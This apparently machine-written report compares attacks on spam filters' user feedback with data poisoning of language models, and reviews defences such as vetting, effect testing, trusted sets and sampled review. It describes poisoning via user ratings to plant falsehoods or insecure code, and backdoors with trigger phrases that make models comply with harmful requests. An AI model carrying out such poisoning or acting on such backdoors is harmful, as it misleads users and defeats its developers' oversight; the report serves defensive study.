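# Restricting what deployed language models learn from to vetted data, trusted users or reviewed batches

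## The argument from spam filters to language models

Spam filters learned from their users well before language models did. A learning filter uses messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. When a webmail user clicks "not spam", that click can become a training label, and the retrained filter sorts everybody's mail. A language model works much like this if its developer keeps training it after release on users' ratings of its answers, because all users share a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

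The case for restricting what such a model learns from can then run as follows.

1. Spam filters that accepted open feedback, meaning labels from any user with no check on the user or the label, came under attack through that feedback.
2. Operators who controlled the source of their labels had a sounder signal to train on.
3. Language models that learn from open feedback are exposed in a similar way.
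4. So developers of language models should control what those models learn from.

This is an argument from analogy, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Records from a working mail service show the attacks on filters. The evidence on controlled labels comes mostly from the design of one system, Hotmail's. Experiments support the claim that language models are exposed to such attacks, but the models tested were far smaller than those that companies now sell.

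### Votes from hijacked accounts

The best evidence that spammers targeted the feedback itself comes from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which analysed four months of voting records at a large webmail provider. Providers relied on users' votes to identify spam quickly. Spammers already controlled large numbers of compromised accounts, which they had taken over from their owners and operated through bots (automated programs). Ramachandran and colleagues found that these accounts were used to vote as well as to send spam.

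They named the practice a vote gaming attack. Spam arrives in an account that the spammer controls, and a bot marks it "not spam". The provider's system records the message as legitimate, which counts in favour of the internet address that sent it. That address can then send mail for longer before the filter blocks it, so other users receive more spam. This delay is enough for the spammer, who doesn't need to corrupt what the filter has learned about spam in general.

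Detectors in use at the time missed these voters, presumably because they looked for accounts that sent spam and these accounts mostly voted. Ramachandran and colleagues instead grouped accounts by similarities in their behaviour, a technique called clustering. It relies on the idea that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network, which Ramachandran (2011) stated about spam in general in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*. Thousands of accounts casting the same strange votes therefore look suspicious, even if any one of those votes could pass for a misclick. The method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%, and it was nearly ten times as effective as the earlier clustering methods.

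The 1.1 million are accounts that the method flagged, and "potentially" is the researchers' own word. If the false-positive rate has its usual meaning, the share of innocent accounts that the method flags, it would wrongly flag 170,000 of every hundred million innocent accounts. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how much extra spam got through. But the premise requires only that attackers found the vote worth corrupting, and people who organise bots on this scale to click "not spam" evidently did.

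The danger was already known before 2011. Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent whose latest junk mail figures are from August 2002, describes two attacks on a filter that learns from votes. In one, a spammer opens an account, sends it millions of spam messages and classifies them all as good. In the other, the spammer sends small amounts of good mail from an internet address, waits until the filter has learned to trust the address, and then switches to spam.

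The switching attack deserves more attention than it usually gets in this argument, because every vote in it is honest. Users who received the good mail correctly marked it as good, so a rule about who may vote would not stop the attack. Microsoft's remedy was to hold back mail when a favourable feature suddenly became much more common, and wait for enough votes on it. A laboratory attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, also used correctly labelled mail. The history of spam therefore supports the claim that attackers will use a learning system's inputs against it, but gives less support to the narrower claim that dishonest voters are the whole problem.

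### The Hotmail panel

Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, is the best-documented case of an operator choosing which users label messages. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, by Chang, Yih and McCann, describes its system, the Feedback Loop, as it ran in 2007. Microsoft polled over 200,000 volunteers daily. It picked messages at random from each volunteer's incoming mail, including messages the existing filter would have sent to the junk folder or deleted, and sent the volunteer a special copy to mark as good or as spam. No volunteer got more than one request a day.

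Hotmail's volunteers could join only by invitation. According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, a column in the marketing trade press, Microsoft sent invitations at random to customers who had held a qualifying account for at least six months. Members came from 200 countries, and 60% of them used Hotmail in a language other than English. Their pooled answers went into Microsoft's filter, SmartScreen, and into a programme run by another company, Return Path, that scored senders' reputations.

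A spammer with one hijacked account has less influence on the panel than with an open "not spam" button. With the button, the account can vote on every message it receives. To join the panel, the account needs an invitation that the spammer cannot apply for, and the operator then picks the message to be labeled. The spammer could flood the account with his own mail to make it likely that one of his messages is drawn, but he would still get only one label a day. Microsoft justified per-user limits in the patent on the grounds that, without them, a spammer who mailed himself a million messages could corrupt the training data single-handed.

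Random invitation also limits an attacker's share of the labels. Under an open vote, he can increase that share by having bots vote all day, but on a capped panel drawn by lot, it depends on the share of accounts he controls. Chang and colleagues worked with 2,672,222 labelled messages from April and May 2007, or about 44,000 a day. This is well short of 200,000, so either many people ignored the request or the researchers had only part of the data. At 44,000 labels a day, a spammer who wanted to supply one label in a hundred would have needed some 440 panel accounts answering every day. Hijacked accounts can still be drawn, but only in proportion to their share of the population the lottery draws from, and the six-month rule excludes accounts newly registered by bots.

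Microsoft's patent also described several ways to check on voters after they were admitted. A patent sets out options, so it doesn't prove that Hotmail used any of these methods.

The most general check is a form of cross-validation, which trains a filter on the votes of about 90% of the users and runs it on the messages that the remaining 10% judged. The filter's verdicts approximate how the 90% would have voted. If a user disagrees with them too often, a person reviews that user's votes or the operator drops them. A variant that needs less computation trains a filter on everybody's votes and then looks for messages on which the filter contradicts the training label. A filter can normally fit a label it was trained on, so a label it cannot fit must conflict badly with many others. According to the patent, this variant catches fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the votes it flags are mistaken.

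A third check, which doesn't need a majority, is for the operator to slip in messages whose correct label it already knows and see who gets them wrong. Under the patent, the operator also keeps a history of each user's contradictions, changes of mind and answers to known messages. It could also poll only paying customers, which would make a crowd of false voters expensive.

Microsoft's patent proposed giving less weight to labels from outside the panel. One source of such labels is the honeypot, an email address never given to a legitimate sender, so everything it receives must be spam. Suppose a user gets 100 messages, half of them spam, and the system asks the user to label one in ten. That yields five labels for good mail and five for spam. A honeypot that receives the same 50 spam messages adds 50 more spam labels, and the filter would be trained as if most mail were spam. The patent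 therefore cuts the weight of the honeypot labels by 95% and the weight of the user's spam labels by half, so that each group counts as 2.5 labels. Spam then has a total weight of five, equal to that of good mail. The patent also proposed giving less weight to reports from an ordinary "Report Spam" button, open to all users, because they "can be biased or untrustworthy in various aspects".

Microsoft proposed to keep using open feedback in Hotmail's spam filter, but to anchor the filter on a panel and give everyone else's reports less weight.

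None of this is a measurement, and nobody is known to have trained the same filter on panel labels and on open votes, attacked both versions and compared the results. Microsoft also wanted a panel because complaints alone give a distorted picture even when nobody is attacking the filter. In the patent's example, a few New York Times subscribers forget that they signed up for its mail and report it as spam, and a filter trained only on their reports blocks the paper for everyone. Users can also report only the mail that the existing filter let through, so their corrections provide little information about good mail lost in the junk folder. ClickZ likewise explained the random invitations as a way to avoid a sample of enthusiasts, as pollsters do. Chang and colleagues defend the data as representative, citing internal studies that found it to be "a reasonable approximation to mail received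 by Hotmail users". The exception was mail from known spammers' addresses, which was often deleted before it could be sampled.

"Sounder" can mean that the panel's labels were more representative or that they were harder to poison. Poisoning is supplying training data in order to change a system's behaviour in a way its developer does not want. The first claim is well supported, at least by the reasoning and by Microsoft's internal checks. The argument about language models depends on the second claim, which follows from the design and seems very plausible, but which no one has quantified.

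A panel surely works better than an open vote that nobody polices, but the history of spam filtering doesn't settle whether it works better than a well-policed one. Ramachandran and colleagues proposed policing an open vote by finding the cheats, and Cloudmark, an anti-spam company, gave more weight to people whose earlier reports had proved correct.

### Ratings as a way into a language model

Preference tuning trains a language model on people's ratings, making well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Many developers use paid raters, and some also use ordinary users' thumbs up and thumbs down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why learning from users' ratings has been considered low-risk. Honest ratings should outweigh a few malicious ones. Preference tuning supposedly changes tone and style but not factual knowledge. And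 users can only rate what the model wrote, so they cannot add their own text to the training data.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, gave their attacker those limited powers. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the response always comes from the model.

It helps to look at what the training does with a rating. Write $p$ for the probability that the model in training gives a certain response to a certain prompt, and $p_0$ for the same probability before training. The quantity

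$$r=\log\frac{p}{p_0}$$

is positive when training has made the response likelier. The main experiments used a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which adjusts the weights so as to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)\right].$$

Here $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs up and $-1$ for a thumbs down, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method reacts, and $z_0$ is a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. Training makes the expression smaller by raising the probability of upvoted responses and lowering that of downvoted ones. The formula represents the user only through $f$. It has no term for who gave the rating or whether the response was true, so any restriction on either has to be applied to the data before it enters the formula.

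An attacker trying to make the model assert something false therefore wants a prompt that leaves it about equally likely to give the true answer and the false one, so that he can reward the false one. If the model never gives the false answer, there is no falsehood to reward, and if it always does, a thumbs up has little left to reinforce. Hillel and colleagues checked that such prompts exist for a strong commercial model as well as for small ones. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, did so in about 47%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

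For the main test they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model of that size, on 2,000 rated examples. A tenth were poisoned to favour the claim that a made-up animal exists. The rest came from a public collection of preference data that stood in for honest users. They then asked the model to choose between a statement that the animal exists and one that it doesn't. The model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training. After training, it did so 51% of the time with the plain version of the attack and 65% with a version that included the targeted question alongside the attacker's prompt. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

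These figures are easy to overinterpret, because a model choosing at random between the two statements would pick the false one 50% of the time. The plain attack thus took the model from firmly rejecting the falsehood to choosing it at roughly chance, and the stronger version led it to choose the falsehood somewhat more often than not. Being limited to ratings weakens the attack considerably. When the researchers dropped the restrictions and wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and stated it unprompted in 93% of open-ended answers.

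The test of dilution used a different falsehood, fake financial news, and varied the amounts of poisoned and honest data. Small models are unreliable on such questions, and this one agreed with the fake headlines 34% of the time before any poisoning. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, it agreed 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while the honest ones are about other things. Honest users who rate recipes and cover letters give no feedback on the false headlines.

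The results are much less alarming when the model has to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the fake news, the researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with up to 40% of them poisoned, and in free answers the model reverted to its original answers. The falsehood appeared only with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. No attacker is likely to supply half of a large developer's feedback. The models for the open-ended tests were also trained with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data, to keep them from breaking down, which may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, given how readily the falsehood surfaced when the researchers could write it in directly.

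The exception was code, where the attacker rewarded programs that switch off a standard security check on web connections. After training with the usual 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that it is harder to teach a model a new fact that contradicts its existing knowledge than to make it favor something it already knows how to do. If they are right, the main worry is that attackers could change a model's habits, such as which of two familiar ways of writing a program it uses when nobody specifies, rather than teach it false facts about imaginary animals.

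The weakest part of the paper is its claim that the attack carries over to another training method. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap in $r$ between them. With the same data, the false claim turned up in 11% of the two-way choices and in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects "comparable to KTO". It is hard to see how 11% is comparable to 51% or 65%, particularly when the untouched model already chose the falsehood 5% of the time. (The wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the level or the increase.)

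DPO does not in itself prevent poisoning. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), researchers poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that handles images and text, then trained the model on that data with DPO. On one task, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in roughly 80% of the cases where it was meant to. On two of the tasks, the effect was strong by the second pass through the data and held through the fifth. The attacker in this study alters the preference data directly, so the result is weak evidence of what a person with only a thumbs-up button can do.

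Hillel and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation, on open models, with a feedback log they assembled themselves. They acknowledge that commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. They showed that preference tuning, at least under KTO, has no built-in defence against a user who follows the rules of the interface. Their study demonstrates that such an attack is possible, but unlike the vote-gaming study, it did not involve real spammers.

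### Share or number

Collecting more data protects a developer if an attacker must poison a certain share of it, but not if a fixed amount of poison is enough. If an attacker has to supply a tenth of all ratings, he would need a hundred thousand to poison a service that collects a million, which is practically out of reach. If a few hundred are enough whatever the total, the service is no safer for having collected more ratings.

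The most thorough test is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. The documents were designed to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger phrase is present, which in this case was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

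That was pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from text gathered mostly off the web. Feedback enters later, so the follow-up experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) are closer to the present question. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference to whether the attack succeeded, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They also cite earlier work by Wan and others, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model, T5, treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

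The dilution test in *LLM Hypnosis* also suggests that adding clean data helps much less than one would expect. Because the attacks are so different, their agreement is some evidence that this finding seems to apply across settings. The number of poisoned examples needed does not, since a hundred failed in one of these settings and succeeded in two others. The finding about clean data has been shown only up to 100,000 clean examples in fine-tuning and 10,000 in preference tuning, and large services presumably collect far more.

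There are other reasons for caution. Souly and colleagues let their attacker write the poisoned text in full, which a user with a rating button cannot do. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the pretraining backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in one set of experiments, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive later safety training. A constant number of poisoned examples may be enough because no clean example contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data counteracts them. Poison on a subject that thousands of honest users also rate might well behave differently, but neither study tested that case.

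These counts include only the examples that reached training, so an attacker may have to plant more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring how much of the content planted on web pages ends up in training data after crawling, extraction and filtering, since ordinary clean-up may already remove some of it. Filtering also affects attacks through ratings. If a developer's filters discard nine out of ten malicious ratings, the attacker must submit ten times as many. Submitting a thousand ratings instead of a hundred is easy if anyone may rate, but much harder if each account gets one rating a day. A limit on volume, like the one on the Hotmail panel, does more against an attack that depends on the number of malicious examples than any amount of extra honest feedback.

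### Where the two cases differ

The differences between a filter and a language model do not all favour the same side.

Spammers send near-identical messages to many people, so when a bot marks one copy as legitimate, other recipients mark theirs as spam. The spammer has to outvote them, which is presumably why spammers need so many accounts. Conversations with a language model rarely repeat in this way. If one user spends an afternoon rewarding insecure code for a particular website, there may be no honest ratings to counter theirs. On this point, a language model is more exposed than a spam filter, and the argument is stronger than the spam analogy suggests.

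Someone who poisons the ratings used to train a language model gets few chances to adjust his attack. He has to wait for the next release to see any effect, and may not learn whether the developer used his ratings at all. A spammer, by contrast, can send himself a test message and see within minutes whether it arrives.

Hotmail's system asked recipients to judge messages that other people had mostly written, so the recipients contributed only the verdict. In a conversation with a language model, the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt, and the attack by Hillel and colleagues depends mostly on the prompt. A developer can copy Hotmail's daily limit and its lottery, so that randomly chosen users rate randomly chosen conversations, but those users will still be rating answers to their own prompts unless the developer shows the conversations to someone else.

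The difference that matters most for the conclusion is in the labels. A spam vote has two possible values, and the operator can soon test the filter that learned from it on the next day's messages and votes. If poisoning has made the filter let a campaign through, panel members will start to mark that campaign as spam. Every check on voters in Microsoft's patent depends on votes being this easy to test. Cross-validation needs messages similar enough for one group's votes to predict another's, and test messages need an answer that the operator knows in advance.

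Even for spam, some messages have no single right label. Chang and colleagues studied gray mail, meaning messages such as newsletters and shop advertisements that some recipients want and others do not. They looked for campaigns in which panel members disagreed about near-identical messages. Between 8.1% and 21.2% of all labelled mail was gray, depending on how much of the disagreement is attributed to mistakes. An ideal filter that gave each campaign the majority's label would still have gone against the recipient's wishes on 1.54% of messages. The panel members were invited and honest, so a check that removes voters for disagreeing with the majority will remove some who merely have different tastes. But Chang and colleagues could at least measure the disagreement, because many people had judged near-identical messages.

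Feedback on a conversation often comes with no answer key or second opinion to check it against. A thumbs up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was short, or that it agreed with the user, and the developer can't tell which from the next day's traffic. Code is the closest to the spam case, because a developer can run a program against tests, and can search it for a disabled security check, as Hillel and colleagues did to score their results. Among open-ended answers, their attack also worked best on code, which is somewhat reassuring because code can be checked. To tell a malicious rating from a sincere one on advice about a quarrel with a landlord, the developer would first have to decide what good advice is.

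## Restricting which examples train the model

A developer who trains only on vetted data has to make that kind of judgment about every example, or find a way around it. Vetting means applying a rule, before an example can affect the weights that serve users, to settle whether the example enters training and how much it counts. The rules differ in the evidence they use:

- Source vetting accepts or rejects everything from one origin, such as a contractor's dataset, without examining the items.
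- Inspection judges each example by its content and its label. Either a person or a program can do it.
- Effect testing compares a model trained with the example to one trained without it.
- Trusted-set correction starts from a few carefully checked examples and uses them to work out what to believe in a much larger, unchecked collection.

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they are applied. Some remove suspicious samples before training, some limit the influence of bad samples during training, and some use a small clean set afterwards to detect or repair a poisoned model. Repairing a trained model may require the same trusted examples as vetting, but this report doesn't count it as vetting.

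Source vetting takes little work because one decision can cover millions of examples. Its weakness is that the person who labels an example often didn't write it. A company may have good reason to trust its employees' reports of spam, but the mail they report still comes from spammers.

### Testing an example by its effect

The attack on SpamBayes exploited this gap. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that pools everyone's mail and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps once a week. The attacker can send mail but has no control over the labels. All the attacker's messages enter training correctly labelled as spam.

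SpamBayes learns from words. It gives each word the score

$$\frac{s}{s+h},$$

where $s$ is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and $h$ is the corresponding share of the legitimate mail. A score near 1 means that the word is typical of spam. After an adjustment for rare words, the filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words and labels the message legitimate, spam or "unsure".

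In a dictionary attack, the spammer sends messages that contain an entire English dictionary, so that training raises the spam score of nearly every word people use. In an illustrative training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and two spam messages has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages raises it to 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore does most of its damage through less common words, because they appear in too few legitimate messages to offset the attack messages.

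Nelson and colleagues found that 101 attack messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the spam filter useless. The version of the attack built from the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussions caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But the attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have forced the attacker to send many more messages.

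Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which aims to block one particular message. For example, a contractor could send the victim spam mentioning a rival's name, products and staff so that the filter learns to block the rival's bid. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

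Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests a candidate message as follows.

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, and then again on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Compare how many of the 50 validation messages each version misclassifies.
4. Repeat this for five independent draws and average the difference.
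5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter significantly worse.

The test caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary one when tried on 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated them. The small training set helps because one message among 21 can have a visible effect that would vanish among 10,000.

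The test failed against focused attacks. A message written to block next week's bid does no harm to the 50 messages in the validation set, because the bid isn't among them. (Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping all the mail and adjusting the filter's thresholds. That rescued legitimate mail from dictionary attacks, but it left almost all spam in the "unsure" category.)

This failure matters more for language models than the success does. A validation set of general questions would also have failed to catch the poisoned ratings of Hillel and colleagues. To catch them, the developer would have had to guess which falsehood or coding habit the attacker was after. Testing examples one at a time is also a problem, because Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 poisoned documents for their pretraining backdoor, and any one of them would presumably have made no measurable difference.

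The procedure is also hard to scale, because it requires five extra training runs per candidate. That is trivial for a program that counts words in 21 messages, but a service that collects a million ratings a day would need five million training runs of a language model each day. A developer could test the ratings in groups, but would then throw out the honest examples in any group that failed.

A more recent method tests the update instead of the example. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes recording the released model's own safe behaviour, previewing each candidate update against that record, and penalizing only updates that would weaken the behaviour. The method doesn't need an outside set of safe answers or a clean reference model. But the preview seems unlikely to detect a change in something the record doesn't cover, which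 is how the focused attack got past the older test.

### What a small trusted set can correct

A developer may have a few hundred carefully checked examples and millions of unchecked ones. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked how much the checked examples can help a learner use the rest. In their "semi-verified" model, the learner has $n$ examples, of which an unknown fraction $\alpha$ come from the distribution the developer wants to learn. The others can be anything, including examples chosen by an adversary. The learner also has $k$ verified examples, which are guaranteed to come from the right distribution.

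This can work even if most of the data is bad. Suppose half the examples form a cloud around one value and the other half form an identical cloud around another. An algorithm can't tell from these data which cloud is real, but it can report both values, and a few verified examples are then enough to choose between them. More generally, Charikar and colleagues give algorithms that produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. Bad data that resembles the good data can't bias the answer much, and bad data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster that the algorithm can isolate. Choosing among $m$ candidates should take only about $\log m$ verified examples.

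When at most half of the examples are real, their guarantee for estimating an average gives an error of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the real data and $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples that are real. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is about $2\sigma$ when a quarter of the data is real and about $10\sigma$ when one example in a hundred is. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the coarse candidate lists of earlier methods left semi-verified learners with large errors, and that the best achievable rates were still an open question. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extended the approach to crowdsourced labels for simple threshold rules.

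The theory assumes that the real data has limited spread and that the training objective is convex, meaning that training can't settle on a solution that is only locally best. Language models' training objectives aren't convex. The theory also requires the verified examples to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and conversations made up by a developer's staff wouldn't meet that requirement.

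Even if all of this held, the guarantee would not address the attacks of most concern here, because it limits the overall error when a large part of the data is bad. An attacker who places 100 poisoned examples among a million corrupts only 0.01% of the data, and a model can be accurate on average while behaving badly whenever a certain phrase appears. If none of the verified examples contains the phrase, they provide no evidence about it. A trusted set should therefore help much more against large numbers of false votes than against a backdoor planted with a few examples.

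### Models that go on learning

Training in instalments lets an attacker watch the model change and adapt the attack. For this case, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated certified bounds, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of damage. They assume that each incoming example is poisoned with probability $\epsilon$, and that the attacker sees all of training and chooses each poisoned example from a permitted set. This is a worst case, and someone attacking a commercial chatbot would see far less.

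A running average illustrates what vetting contributes to such a bound. Let the estimate after each example $z_t$ be

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta\,z_t,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose that inspection rejects anything further than a distance $d$ from the true mean $\mu$. The expected value of the next example is then never more than $\epsilon d$ from $\mu$, so in the long run

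$$\lVert\mathbb{E}[\theta]-\mu\rVert\le\epsilon d.$$

If attackers supply 1% of the examples and inspection lets through nothing more than ten units from the mean, they can shift the expected estimate by at most a tenth of a unit. Restricting sources lowers $\epsilon$ and stricter inspection lowers $d$, and halving either one halves the bound. (Bose and colleagues bound the average squared error, which also includes the extra variability that an adaptive attacker can cause.)

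They calculated certificates for simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, but this model only computed a linear score from the fixed output of an older language model. They left deep networks to future work. Deep networks may behave very differently, because the damage to the running average depends on the attacker's share of the data, whereas the success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of their share.

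Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when a defence can guarantee success for a model that learns from one batch after another. In the methods they study, the weights after batch $t$, written $w_t$, are the values of $w$ that minimize

$$L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the model's average error on the new batch, and the second penalizes moving away from the previous weights. The matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. Rejecting a batch is the extreme case of learning from it cautiously, equivalent to making the penalty infinite so that the weights stay the same.

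| Batches the attacker poisons | Size of each attack | Does it shift the data in a consistent direction? | Can the defender guarantee that the error shrinks to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A steady share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, by checking successive updates |
| A steady share | Limited | No | Yes |

The first row matters most for post-deployment learning. A developer keeps training a model after release partly so that it can follow changes in the world and in what people ask. According to Hu and Duan, the failure occurs because persistent, consistent poisoning becomes statistically indistinguishable from such a change, so a penalty strong enough to keep out the poison also keeps out what the model was meant to learn. The theorem establishes that in some cases no method of this family comes with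 a guarantee, which is a weaker claim than that no defence works. It does not account for outside evidence a developer may have, such as a reviewer's check of whether a news story is true.

Hu and Duan's check for occasional attacks compares the last two updates. A sudden jump in the weights could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch undoing earlier poison, so they calculate a score that removes the influence of everything before those two batches. If the score spikes, they discard both updates. For linear models, with the chance of a false alarm held fixed, they prove that the error from $K$ poisoned batches out of $T$ scales as $K^2/T$. Ten poisoned batches would therefore cause about a hundredth as much error over 10,000 batches as over 100.

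In an image-recognition test with ten of 100 batches poisoned, the score identified every attack. The model's accuracy stayed "deceptively stable", so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the attacks. An older method that mixes stored clean examples into each new batch also worked fairly well against occasional attacks, but did worse than the others when attacks were frequent.

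Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, also worked with images but assumed a much weaker attacker, who sees one batch and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. Ordinary image corruptions in that batch still harmed both what the model had learned and its ability to learn more. The researchers propose detecting such batches from the change each one makes to the weights.

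For language models, the most relevant result concerns attacks split between datasets. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained open models of up to eight billion parameters in two stages, first on example answers and then on preferences. They planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt included the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning about 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the first stage (0.5%) had almost no effect after clean preference tuning with DPO. An attack on the preferences alone had to poison 2% of them to succeed completely. With the 22 poisoned examples already in place, poisoning 1% or less of the preferences was enough for a success rate near 100%. When a separate reward model guided the second stage, the attack worked only if both stages were poisoned.

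Vetting each dataset by its own effect can therefore pass two datasets that are dangerous together. A developer who trains on feedback every month keeps adding training stages, and poison that had no visible effect in March could still affect the model in June. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this, but they found that clean tuning deactivated the backdoor without removing it, which suggests this is possible.

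### How much a review team can read

Having people read the examples avoids some of these problems but requires a lot of labour. If a service collected a million ratings a day and a reviewer needed one minute for each, reading them all would take about 2,080 people working eight hours every day.

Auditing a random 1% would take 21 people. But if an attacker submits 100 poisoned ratings, the probability that the audit misses all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Even if the reviewers find one, the other 99 or so remain in the training data unless the developer can use it to trace the others.

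The developer could instead train only on the 1% that reviewers have read. On average, that 1% would include only one of the 100 poisoned ratings, and a reviewer might reject it. If the attack needs 100 poisoned examples in training, the attacker would have to submit around 10,000 a day, or 100,000 if reviewers catch nine in ten.

This benefit exists only if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Random selection leaves the attacker's share at one rating in 10,000, so if the share decided whether attacks succeed, discarding 99% of the data would achieve nothing and all the protection would come from the reviewers' judgment. The protection also weakens over time if the developer keeps old data. An attacker who submits 100 ratings every day will have had about 100 of them selected for review after 100 days.

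This restriction leaves 990,000 ratings a day unused. That is probably tolerable for common subjects, since the remaining 10,000 are still five times the size of the training set in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment. The loss matters more for rare subjects. If users rate 200 answers a day about an unusual programming library, only two of those ratings are used for training. Rare subjects would also have the least feedback from honest users to counteract a few poisoned examples.

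Reviewers needn't choose at random, however. Active learning lets the model select the examples whose labels would teach it most. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested it on a stream of mail. The filter gives each message a score $p$, whose sign is the verdict and whose distance from zero is a measure of confidence. One rule requests a label with probability

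$$\frac{b}{b+|p|},$$

where $b$ is a setting that the operator chooses. With $b=0.1$, a message with a score of zero always goes to a person, and one with a score of 1 does so 9% of the time. Another rule requests a label only when $|p|$ is below a fixed cutoff.

Sculley's filters reached the same accuracy with as little as 10% of the labels that random selection needed. Label requests also declined as the filters improved. By the end of one test, two of the rules were selecting fewer than 1% of messages for labeling.

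These savings come from not reviewing messages that the filter classifies with high confidence, which is risky when someone is trying to mislead the filter. Under the fixed cutoff, a filter that is confidently wrong never gets corrected. Sculley describes such a learner as "never in doubt, but never correct", though he found that this wasn't a problem in practice with data that nobody had manipulated. The probabilistic rule gives every message some chance of review.

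Active learning also weakens the lottery. If the model trains only on reviewed examples and the uncertain ones are selected for review, an attacker can raise his odds of being selected by submitting uncertain examples. Hillel and colleagues' attack on factual claims already needs prompts on which the model's answers are divided. Selecting for that kind of uncertainty would send more of the poisoned examples to reviewers, which helps if they recognise them but lets more poison into training if they don't. A sensible compromise would be to use active learning to choose which examples to inspect for attacks, and a lottery to choose which ones enter training.

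### Whether reviewers know better

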